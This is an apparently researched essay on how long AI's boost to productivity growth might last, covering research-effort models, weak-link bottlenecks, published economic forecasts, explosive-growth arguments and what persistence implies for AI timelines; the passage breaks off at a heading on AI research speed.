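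So far, a few occupations account for much of the use of AI. Baily and colleagues cite data from the AI company Anthropic showing that programmers and scientists make up a much larger share of the use of its Claude models than of jobs. Occupations with about 88 percent of American jobs account for a share of use no larger than their share of jobs. If programming and writing are the easiest work to improve, later gains will be smaller, as they were for computers after 2004.

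AI could escape this pattern if each improvement opens up new uses. ChatGPT answered questions when it came out in 2022, and within three years programmers could delegate whole debugging jobs to AI agents. The cost of training a model of a given size also halved about every eight months through 2024. But chips kept improving after 2004 too, while their effect on growth faded.

AI may also be replacing an older source of growth. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe the view that AI is only one more layer on top of computers, whose big gains are largely over. Similarly, Baily and colleagues note that if the gains from earlier machine learning are running out, generative AI will have to match them just to keep productivity growing at its recent pace.

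### How quickly new ideas get harder to find

The standard equation for research, which Jones (2022) reviews in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, links productivity growth to the effort people put into finding new ideas. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it is:

TFP growth = (research effort)^λ ÷ (TFP level)^β

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises growth by only 41 percent, because some researchers pursue the same ideas.

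The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 10 percent rise in TFP cuts the growth that a fixed number of researchers can produce by about 25 percent if β is 3, but by only 2 percent if β is 0.2. Growth therefore holds steady only if research effort keeps rising. In the long run, TFP growth equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. If λ is 1 and β is 3, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year.

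Suppose AI doubles research productivity once and never improves again. TFP growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent a year, then gradually falls back as the extra progress uses up ideas faster. The table assumes that λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort keeps growing by 3 percent a year.

| Years after the jump | TFP growth (percent a year) | TFP compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | same |
| 5 | 1.8 | 4% higher |
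| 13.5 | 1.5 | 10% higher |
| 30 | 1.3 | 17% higher |
| 50 | 1.1 | 21% higher |

The gain from doubling research productivity takes decades to level off at 26 percent, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. A bigger jump in growth fades faster. If growth rose to 4 percent, it would be halfway back to its original rate, at 2.5 percent, after about 7 years.

To keep growth at 2 percent, effective research effort would have to grow by 6 percent a year instead of 3. AI would have to make up the difference by doubling research productivity about every 23 years. AI has recently progressed faster than that, but the productivity gains would have to occur in research across the whole economy, including farming, medicine and construction.

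#### How well economists know beta

The figure of 3 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern across the US economy. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had fallen somewhat, so research productivity was down by a factor of 41. They estimated β at 3.4 for the economy, and Jones rounds the later estimate to about 3. With a β of 3.4, the boost in the example would be half gone after 12 years instead of 13.5.

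The working paper also gives a figure of 13 years for research productivity to halve. This describes how quickly research has become less productive while effort was growing. It is a different quantity from the 13.5 years in the example, and the two numbers are similar only by coincidence.

Estimates of β vary widely between fields. Bloom and colleagues found 0.2 for computer chips and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn, and by one measure research on cotton had become easier. With β at 0.2, the boost in the example would take 203 years to fall halfway back. The economy-wide figure is also imprecise, because it measures effort by spending on research and other creative work, including films and books, and ideas by TFP, which changes for many reasons besides new ideas.

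The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* answers the pessimistic reading by arguing that people also get better at finding ideas, and that progress has sped up over the long run. If ideas only got harder to find, growth would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers. The equation allows for this, since larger populations and better tools both raise effective research effort. How long an AI boost lasts therefore depends largely on how long AI can keep raising that effort.

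One-off improvements can raise growth for decades. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth in US income per person since 1950. Most of the rest came from changes that must eventually stop, such as a growing share of people working in research. Longer schooling added about 0.5 points a year, until education levels flattened out in the 1990s. As these sources run out, growth without AI could fall, so an AI boost might only keep growth where it is.

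### Can AI keep research effort growing?

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is an invention in the method of invention, partly because it could help researchers in several ways. It can fill gaps in imperfect data, such as blurred telescope images, and analyse large amounts of text. It can also simulate products before anyone builds them, and draft grant applications and literature reviews.

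Baily and colleagues' evidence that this is happening is suggestive at best. About 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research since 2023, and scientists are among the heaviest users of Claude. This shows that researchers use AI, but not that they find more ideas per hour. Baily and colleagues also point to a 50 percent rise in AI-related patents, but that rise was over by 2019, and a patent on AI is different from an invention made with AI's help. They leave open whether drafting with AI saves time after someone checks the results.

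The case for a long boost is stronger if AI can replace researchers as well as help them. Training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, and the number of scientists can't grow much faster than the population indefinitely. Companies can get more AI researchers by buying chips or making the models more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth, so being able to add AI researchers this way would remove the main limit on long-run growth.

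According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that if AI replaced people in generating ideas, it could in principle lead to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. But they expected that, in practice, sectors that are hard to improve would prevent this.

#### When growth speeds up without limit

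If AI lets money buy research effort, higher TFP can raise output, which pays for more AI research, which raises TFP again. Growth speeds up without limit if the extra research more than offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas as TFP rises. When λ is 1, this requires research effort to rise by more than β percent for each 1 percent rise in TFP.

If society spends a fixed share of output on AI research, research effort rises in proportion to output. Workers earn about two-thirds of income today, and at that share a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output, and so research effort, by 1.5 percent, once investment has responded. That is less than the 3 percent needed to sustain growth if β is 3, so growth still fades, but more slowly. The boost in the example takes 27 years to fall halfway back instead of 13.5.

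As AI takes over more work, labour's share of income could fall, which would strengthen the feedback. If that share fell below a third, a 1 percent rise in TFP would raise output, and so research effort, by more than 3 percent, and growth would keep accelerating. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says more simply that growth explodes when each dollar spent on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

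In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second kind of feedback, in which progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software speeds up chip design. They conclude that growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

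Software matters so much in this simulation because ideas may be easier to find there. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a simple test. If the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it, automated AI research should keep speeding itself up. The whole economy fails this test, since research effort has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s and TFP by much less. Chips pass, because the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent.

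Algorithms have improved quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Applying the test also requires knowing how quickly research effort grew, but AI companies publish little about how they divide their spending between staff, data and computing.

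Cunningham and colleagues directly estimate how much improvements in AI raise the productivity of AI research. For AI progress to speed up by itself, with no extra people or chips, a one-point gain on an index of AI ability must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that since AI coding agents arrived, a one-point gain has made it about 9 percent more productive. This rough estimate is below the threshold, but they think the effect has been getting stronger and might pass the threshold soon.

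Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate when a technology helps improve itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that earlier technologies did this too, since engineers use better chips to design the next ones. AI may be different because it can take over a growing share of the work of building its successors. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that better AI may not help with the tasks that are holding research up, and more research may not produce better AI.

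Even feedback above the threshold could produce only a temporary burst of growth. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of this feedback to change as AI research runs short of computing, data or human judgement. They also warn that any speed-up might be confined to narrow abilities, such as improving scores on AI research tests, rather than the broad abilities the rest of the economy needs.

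### The tasks AI can't do

Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links." Conversable Economist quotes Jones's example that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. One weak link is deciding what to calculate, which a person still has to do.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much weak links could limit the gains from AI. The result depends on how easily the economy can replace one task with more of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If a group of tasks that now accounts for a share *s* of costs became free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by:

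(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to three cases. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in most of their calculations.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All work done by thinking (a third of costs) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
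| 95% of everything | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With σ at 0.3, even unlimited free cognitive work would raise output only once, by about a fifth. Spread over ten years, that would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end. Further gains would depend on how quickly people improved at the remaining work, such as rewiring buildings or running a kindergarten. But these results vary greatly with σ and with the share of tasks that AI eventually does.

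Jones and Tonetti also use weak links to explain past growth. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of American TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks they already did, but the remaining tasks would have held the economy back.

The estimate rests on weak data, however. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines were doing each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their tasks. If automation proceeded half as quickly as ChatGPT judged, that figure falls to 0.1 points.

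Weak links limit the size of a boost more clearly than its length. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI automates research as well as production, and growth speeds up for at least fifty years as machines take over more tasks. They measure the strength of this feedback with a number that combines β with how much new ideas improve machines and people. Growth eventually explodes if that number exceeds 1.

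If machines keep improving as they have across American business, the number is 0.95, and growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, the number is 2.06, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The 0.95 estimate is so close to the threshold of 1 that a slightly lower β would put it above.

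#### How each side replies

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists consider a serious limit. The optimists' best reply is that weak links limit growth only while they last. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than they are willing to consider, and mainly for that reason expects much faster growth than they do.

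Jones answers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains arrive only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, so rapid progress on most tasks can coincide with slow growth for years. In the table, at a σ of 0.3, raising the automated share of work from a third to 95 percent triples output, but the remaining 5 percent keeps it from rising further. The disagreement is therefore partly about the last few tasks, and AI's record on the earlier ones is a poor guide to those.

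There is little evidence about how quickly AI will automate the last tasks that people still do. Some of these tasks need robots as well as better software, and people may insist on having humans do others, such as caring for an elderly relative. An AI boost could slow down when only such tasks are left, or speed up when machines learn to do them.

### Experiments, chips and energy

Research has weak links too, like the testing that the software team's releases still needed. If a new battery takes ten years to develop, and six of those years are spent building and ageing test cells, it would still take six years even if design and analysis were instant.

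AI can shorten some of this waiting by helping researchers choose which experiments to run. Baily and colleagues cite machine learning that predicts the properties of new metal alloys, which reduces the need for physical tests. Companies can also run more tests side by side, though some tests depend on the results of earlier ones. Drug and crop trials take time that more thinking can't remove, and regulators may decide how long they last.

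AI research depends less on physical processes, but it needs a great deal of computing. Researchers use chips to train models, test new ideas and run the AI systems that help them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of chips for any of these uses could weaken the feedback, because even many good ideas lead to little progress if they can't be tested. They also note that algorithms have historically improved alongside growth in computing, so software progress might slow if growth in the supply of chips did.

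Spending on chips and data centres can't keep growing at its current pace for long. In the forecast that the Windfall Trust discussed, the largest cloud companies' spending grows by 44 percent in 2027. At that rate, it would make up more than half of US private fixed investment by 2030 if total investment stayed the same. Power supplies could limit growth even sooner. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, unless AI had already made the economy grow much faster.

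The investment could also turn out to be a mistake. Companies can't easily repurpose data centres, and Baily and colleagues warn that past investment booms based on wrong forecasts have had substantial costs. A slump in AI investment would slow the growth of research effort just when the research equation requires more of it.

Falling prices are the best reason to think the supply of computing could keep growing anyway. Baily and colleagues compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about 50 times as many calculations per second. Calculations per second per dollar therefore grew about 27 percent a year. If that continued, even a fixed budget would let the computing available for research grow far faster than the 6 percent a year needed to hold TFP growth at 2 percent in the earlier example. But computing is only one part of research effort, and computer prices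 have been rising in 2026.

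## What economic forecasts for AI assume about persistence

Most published forecasts treat AI as a one-time productivity gain spread over a set number of years. Economists can estimate the size of the gain from studies of how much time AI saves on particular tasks. They have much less evidence about how many years the gain will take to arrive, which determines both the size of the yearly boost and when it ends.

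### Adding up the tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the gain with a version of Hulten's theorem, which links small improvements in parts of an economy to the national total:

long-run rise in TFP = share of output from tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, applied the same formula for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon estimated that generative AI could do the tasks that produce 40 percent of American output, and assumed that firms would find 23 percent of those worthwhile to automate. Studies of customer service, writing, programming and similar work put the average saving in labour costs at about 25 percent. Arnon expects the affected share of output to reach about 15 percent within two decades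 and the saving in labour costs to reach 40 percent over the coming decades.

The table works through the calculation. It assumes that labour makes up 60 percent of the cost of the affected tasks.

| | Arnon, current tools | Arnon, later tools | Current tools, Acemoglu's narrower list of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that AI could affect | 40% | | 20% |
| Output that firms find worth automating | 9.2% | 15% | 4.6% |
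| Saving in labour costs | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Saving in total costs | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Total gain in TFP | 1.4% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The result for later tools is close to Arnon's forecast of a 3.7 percent gain by 2075. Acemoglu's estimate is a gain of at most about 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90 percent of, while Arnon included tasks it could do at least half of.

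The share of tasks worth automating may be the least certain step in the estimate. If firms automated every exposed task with current tools, the total gain would be 6 percent instead of 1.4 percent.

### Choosing the number of years

The formula gives the total gain but not how long it takes to arrive. A gain of 7 percent adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over ten years, 0.35 over twenty and 0.23 over thirty. A forecaster who chooses a shorter period is therefore assuming a larger annual boost that ends sooner.

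In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or about 16 percent in total. They based the ten-year duration on the electric motor and the personal computer. By their figures, both booms began about 20 years after the invention, when roughly half of American businesses had adopted it, and raised productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years.

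The parallel between the electric motor and the personal computer is loose. Hatzius and colleagues date the motor to about 1890 and the personal computer to 1981. The productivity surges that followed began around 1919 and 1995, so the delays were about 29 and 14 years. Ten years is a fair estimate of how long the boosts from factory motors and computers lasted, but it is much too short if electricity's boost lasted until 1973.

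Hatzius and colleagues also tested slower adoption. The yearly boost falls to 0.7 percentage points if adoption takes 20 years and to 0.5 if it takes 30, because the same total gain is spread over more years.

The predicted ten-year boom starts when about half of businesses use generative AI. The Census Bureau's figures and a ten-year S-curve put that point in late 2029, so the boom would last until about 2039.

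### What happens after the boost

Arnon's forecast is unusual in showing how the boost rises and then shrinks. It multiplies the total gain by an adoption rate based on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. About ten years after each of these reached the mass market, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed sharply. In the forecast, AI therefore adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027, with a peak of about 0.2 in 2032. The boost halves by the end of the 2030s and eventually settles just below 0.04 points a year.

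That last 0.04 points is a tiny growth effect, while everything else in the forecast is a level effect. The growth effect occurs because the industries most exposed to AI were already improving faster than the rest, and AI makes them a larger part of the economy.

Arnon's assumed adoption path may already be too slow. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, a level that earlier technologies took about a decade to reach. Far fewer used it daily, so the gap between actual adoption and Arnon's path may be smaller than it looks. If firms also use AI more intensively than Arnon expected, the boost will peak earlier and higher and fade sooner.

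Other forecasts end while the boost is still growing. In October 2023 Goldman Sachs added AI to its main economic forecast, with a much smaller effect than in its March study. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) puts the boost to US growth at 0.1 percentage points in 2027, rising to 0.4 in 2034. If the rise is steady, output would be about 2 percent higher by 2034, and the boost would be largest in the forecast's final year. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* uses the same estimate as the March study, that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks in rich countries, so the two forecasts differ mostly in timing.

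The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that AI will add 0.1 points a year to productivity growth from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. That would make output about 1 percent higher by 2036, Fortune (2026) reported. CBO's budget reports look ten years ahead, so the 2036 end date is not a prediction of when AI's effect will fade. CBO expects growth in potential output to slow from 2.1 percent a year in 2026–30 to 1.8 percent in 2031–36 because output per worker will grow more slowly, according to *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The Trump administration forecasts faster growth, at 3.0 percent a year.

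These assumptions affect budget projections. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper from July 2026, simulates four AI scenarios over ten years and finds that the economic growth rate affects projected deficits far more than any other variable.

Some researchers assume that the boost lasts. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and the climate. Without AI, growth in income per person falls to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. If AI resembles computers, growth holds at about 2.1 percent from mid-century on, and if it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. The actual boost from computers faded within about ten years, but the computer-like scenario still has growth 0.3 percentage points higher at the end of the century.

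| Forecast | Yearly boost (points) | How long it lasts | What happens next | Where the time path comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Up to 0.07 | 10 years | Level effect only | Assumption |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 (range 0.3 to 2.9) | 10 years after half of firms adopt | Level effect only | Electric motors and personal computers |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2023 | 0.1 in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 | Still rising in 2034 | Forecast stops | Assumed gradual adoption |
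| Arnon | 0.2 at the 2032 peak | Halves by about 2040 | Just below 0.04 a year | Computers, internet, smartphones, cloud |
| CBO | 0.1 | At least to 2036 | Forecast stops | Ten-year budget reports |
| Ye and colleagues, computer-like AI | 0.3 in 2100 | To 2100 | Model stops | Assumption |
| Ye and colleagues, industrial revolution | 2.3 in 2100 | To 2100 | Model stops | Assumption |

The sizes are only roughly comparable because Hatzius and colleagues forecast labour productivity, Goldman Sachs forecast total output, Ye and colleagues use income per person, and the others use TFP. Published estimates also vary more than this selection suggests. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of forecasts, lists 0.2 points a year from an International Monetary Fund study and 0.4 to 1.3 points from one by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

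### When AI keeps improving

Task-based forecasts depend on what AI can do when the economist lists the tasks, and AI can now do more than the older lists include. Hatzius and colleagues used a seven-point scale of difficulty and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. Level 6 includes analysing the cost of medical care at every hospital in the United States. They calculated that AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to growth if it were limited to level 2, and 2.9 points if it could handle level 6.

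Current models are well past level 4. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in fluid mathematics, and tests in which each new generation of models completes longer programming jobs. On ability alone, the most powerful AI in the 2023 study now describes current models better than the main case does. The forecast of 2.9 points a year may still be wrong, because it also depends on firms adopting AI within ten years and on displaced workers finding new jobs that are nearly as productive.

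Arnon's estimates are also dated, since some of the savings figures come from studies of ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The forecast assumes that better tools will increase the savings, but only from 25 to 40 percent, and over decades.

If AI keeps improving, the productivity boost is larger and lasts longer. Suppose today's AI can cut costs by 25 percent on tasks that make up 10 percent of output. The total gain is 2.5 percent, or 0.25 points a year over ten years. Five years later, better AI can cut costs by 40 percent on tasks that make up 20 percent of output, which raises the total gain to 8 percent. Firms take another ten years to get the extra 5.5 percent.

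| Years | Boost that today's abilities imply (points a year) | Boost with the improvement (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6–10 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 11–15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 16 onwards | 0 | 0 |

The original forecast looks accurate for five years, but after that it is too low by a factor of three. It also puts the end of the boost five years too early. Each further improvement would delay the end again, but growth would still return to its old rate once improvements stopped or firms ran out of tasks to automate.

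The formula itself also becomes unreliable as AI improves, because Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes. If cognitive work made up a third of costs and all of it became free, the formula would give a 33 percent gain. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links calculation gives about 20 percent if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and 240 percent if they are much easier to substitute.

The most important omission is AI's effect on research and development. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves this out. For example, as deep learning spreads to more fields, research could come to rely more on computing and less on people, which might double productivity growth. Arnon acknowledges also leaving this out, along with new products and new kinds of work, and notes that the effect on innovation could be positive or negative.

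Forecasts that leave out research in effect assume that AI is like the light bulb in Baily and colleagues' comparison, which gave only a temporary boost. This may be right, but the task estimates can't test it, because they measure how quickly people do existing work. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate?* treats a longer-lasting boost as a risk to its forecast, and lists faster adoption and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, as the main ways growth could turn out higher.

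### Growth that feeds itself

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, output would more than double in three years and grow almost fourteenfold in ten.

Davidson's argument starts with the history of world growth, which took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. A simple curve fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE implies that output would approach infinity by 2047. Davidson doesn't treat that as a prediction, but does try to explain why growth used to accelerate.

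The explanation is a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. If AI could do the work of people, including researchers, the loop could start again, with AI systems in place of a growing population.

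Because the boost has no fixed total in this account, it lasts until something other than full adoption stops it, such as tasks that AI can't do or ideas that become too hard to find. Later models, such as those of Davidson and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti, differ on how soon that happens.

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Davidson also considered stagnation plausible, since population growth is slowing and fewer new people will enter research. For the near future, Davidson gave more weight to steady 2 percent growth, which rests on more recent and better data than estimates of output thousands of years ago.

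In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, Rinehart (2024) expects artificial general intelligence within his lifetime but rejects explosive growth. He argues that it would require firms and consumers to adapt immediately and data centres to get permits without delay. He also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who points out that ten years at 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of ordinary progress, and doubts that growth models work so far outside the conditions they were built for.

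Rinehart overstates how fast adoption must be for explosive growth. Infinite output in a finite time would require adoption without delays, but growth of 30 percent a year would require only much faster adoption than in the past. History still supports his view that this would be hard, since factories took decades to get a productivity surge from electric motors. A better objection to Davidson is that the old feedback loop worked through people, who spread gradually and could do every kind of work, while AI may be able to do only some of it.

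### What experts expect when asked

Economists and AI forecasters give very different forecasts of growth, partly because surveys ask them different questions. Davidson cites the most recent expert survey he could find on growth to 2100. On average, the experts forecast that world income per person would grow 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Every expert was at least 90 percent sure that growth would average less than 5 percent.

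Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had a very different view. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, and estimated its chance of arriving at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100.

The survey is weaker evidence against Cotra than it seems. The organisers showed the experts growth data for 1900 to 2000 and began with a warm-up question about recent American growth. They did not mention the much longer history of accelerating growth or advanced AI, and did not ask about outcomes the experts thought less than 10 percent likely. The experts also did not specialise in long-run growth, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

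The question about average growth could also miss explosive growth late in the century. If income grew by 2 percent a year for 71 years and then by 30 percent a year for nine, the average over the 80 years would be about 4.8 percent, still below the 5 percent threshold. An expert could therefore have given the same answer as everyone else while expecting explosive growth in the 2090s, though probably few did.

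Economists, technologists and others answered a 2026 survey on how AI would affect output, the share of people in work or looking for it, and other parts of the economy. A team at Yale used the answers to build a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the last decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). That would leave productivity about 3.5 percent higher after five years than growth at the old rate. The scenario doesn't show how far the technologists' answers differed from the economists'.

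Jason Furman said in July 2026 that he expects American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine, according to Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). He thinks that perhaps one firm in ten has worked out how to use AI well, and that productivity would keep rising even if the models stopped improving, because firms use only a small part of what the models can already do. After ten years, output per hour would be about 10 percent higher with 2.5 percent growth than with 1.5 percent growth, and more than twice as high with 10 percent growth.

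## What persistence means for AI timelines and risk scenarios

People who doubt short AI timelines often argue that AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies, will spread slowly and bring a boost that fades, so the change it causes should be slow and limited. This argument is well supported as a forecast of output per hour. But most short timelines depend on the speed of AI research inside a few companies, and steam engines and electric motors are weaker guides to that.

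### The argument from earlier technologies

In Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, the economist Robin Hanson expects AI, like earlier general-purpose technologies (GPTs), to take decades to have clear effects on economic growth or the share of people in work. During the internet boom of the late 1990s, many people believed that a new economy had made the old rules obsolete. Economists who had studied steam, electricity and personal computers expected the gains to take decades because firms had to reorganise first, and Hanson thinks they were basically right. He counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together, ending in about 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon". He thinks AI will probably transform the economy eventually, unless a falling population stalls innovation first.

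People can correctly predict what a technology will do but expect it far too soon. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Anyone who guessed then that engines would replace horses was right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Steam engines were too heavy for farmland, so practical tractors needed the internal combustion engine. For a time, railways increased the demand for horses, because horses carried goods to and from the stations.

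In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a broader outlook on the same pattern. They distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products, and both from the spread of the products through the economy. They argue that however quickly the methods improve, the products spread only as fast as organisations and laws can adapt, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect the transformation to take decades and think people can stay in control of AI throughout.

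In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) accepts that general-purpose technologies usually bring broad economic, military and political changes gradually and unevenly, but doubts that every case fits this pattern. If AI replaced human labour in most kinds of work, Garfinkel thinks the closest comparisons would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

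The historical evidence that productivity gains arrive late is stronger than the evidence that they fade. Every earlier surge came decades after the technology was introduced, but growth clearly returned to its previous rate only after the computer surge. A 35-year delay, as with computers, would end in about 2057 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, or in about 2047 if counted from the takeoff of deep learning in 2012. If AI is a late stage of computing, most of the delay may already be over.

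### Replies to the argument

One reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so some of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total.

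Revenue shows that customers are buying far more AI each year, but it doesn't show that they have reorganised their work. Hanson argues that making money with AI takes much more than internet delivery and an understanding of ordinary language, which others cite as reasons it will spread quickly. Faster adoption would also make the boost higher and shorter, so the gains would come sooner but wouldn't last.

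A stronger reply is that AI might replace workers as well as assist them. Electric motors raised productivity slowly because managers had to work out how to use them. A firm doesn't redesign itself before hiring an experienced person, because the new employee finds out what needs doing. AI systems that could do the same would supply much of the labour that reorganisation requires. Replacement can also happen quickly. A publisher can stop commissioning illustrations on the day an image generator becomes good enough, whereas an illustrator may take years to get the most from new software.

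If AI can replace workers, the size of the workforce also stops depending on births and schooling. *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind's Shane Legg and colleagues, considers what would happen even if AI never got better than a person. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, 1,000 copies of such an AI would become 100 million in five years if the number that companies could run grew tenfold a year, or about 243,000 if it tripled each year. This scenario therefore also depends on persistence, in this case how long computing keeps growing quickly.

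A third reply concerns risk more than growth. An AI that could break into well-defended networks or take over AI research would be dangerous as soon as one company had it, even if other companies had not changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that ability is different from power, since a capable system still needs access to money, machines and networks. That is a reason to control access carefully, but it is less reassuring if the company that builds the system also gives it access to its own computers to speed up research.

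### How fast AI research is moving

The research speed-up is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than without it, and it can rise without changing national output per hour. Computer chips are a closer precedent for it than electric motors, because engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. When chip generations shortened from three years to two in the 1990s, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace. Generations later averaged 2.3 years, or about 1.3 times the old pace. Roughly two-fifths of the extra speed therefore disappeared in about a decade, even though chipmakers kept adding researchers. Over the same period, the productivity boost from computers disappeared almost completely.

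#### Anthropic's measure of its own research

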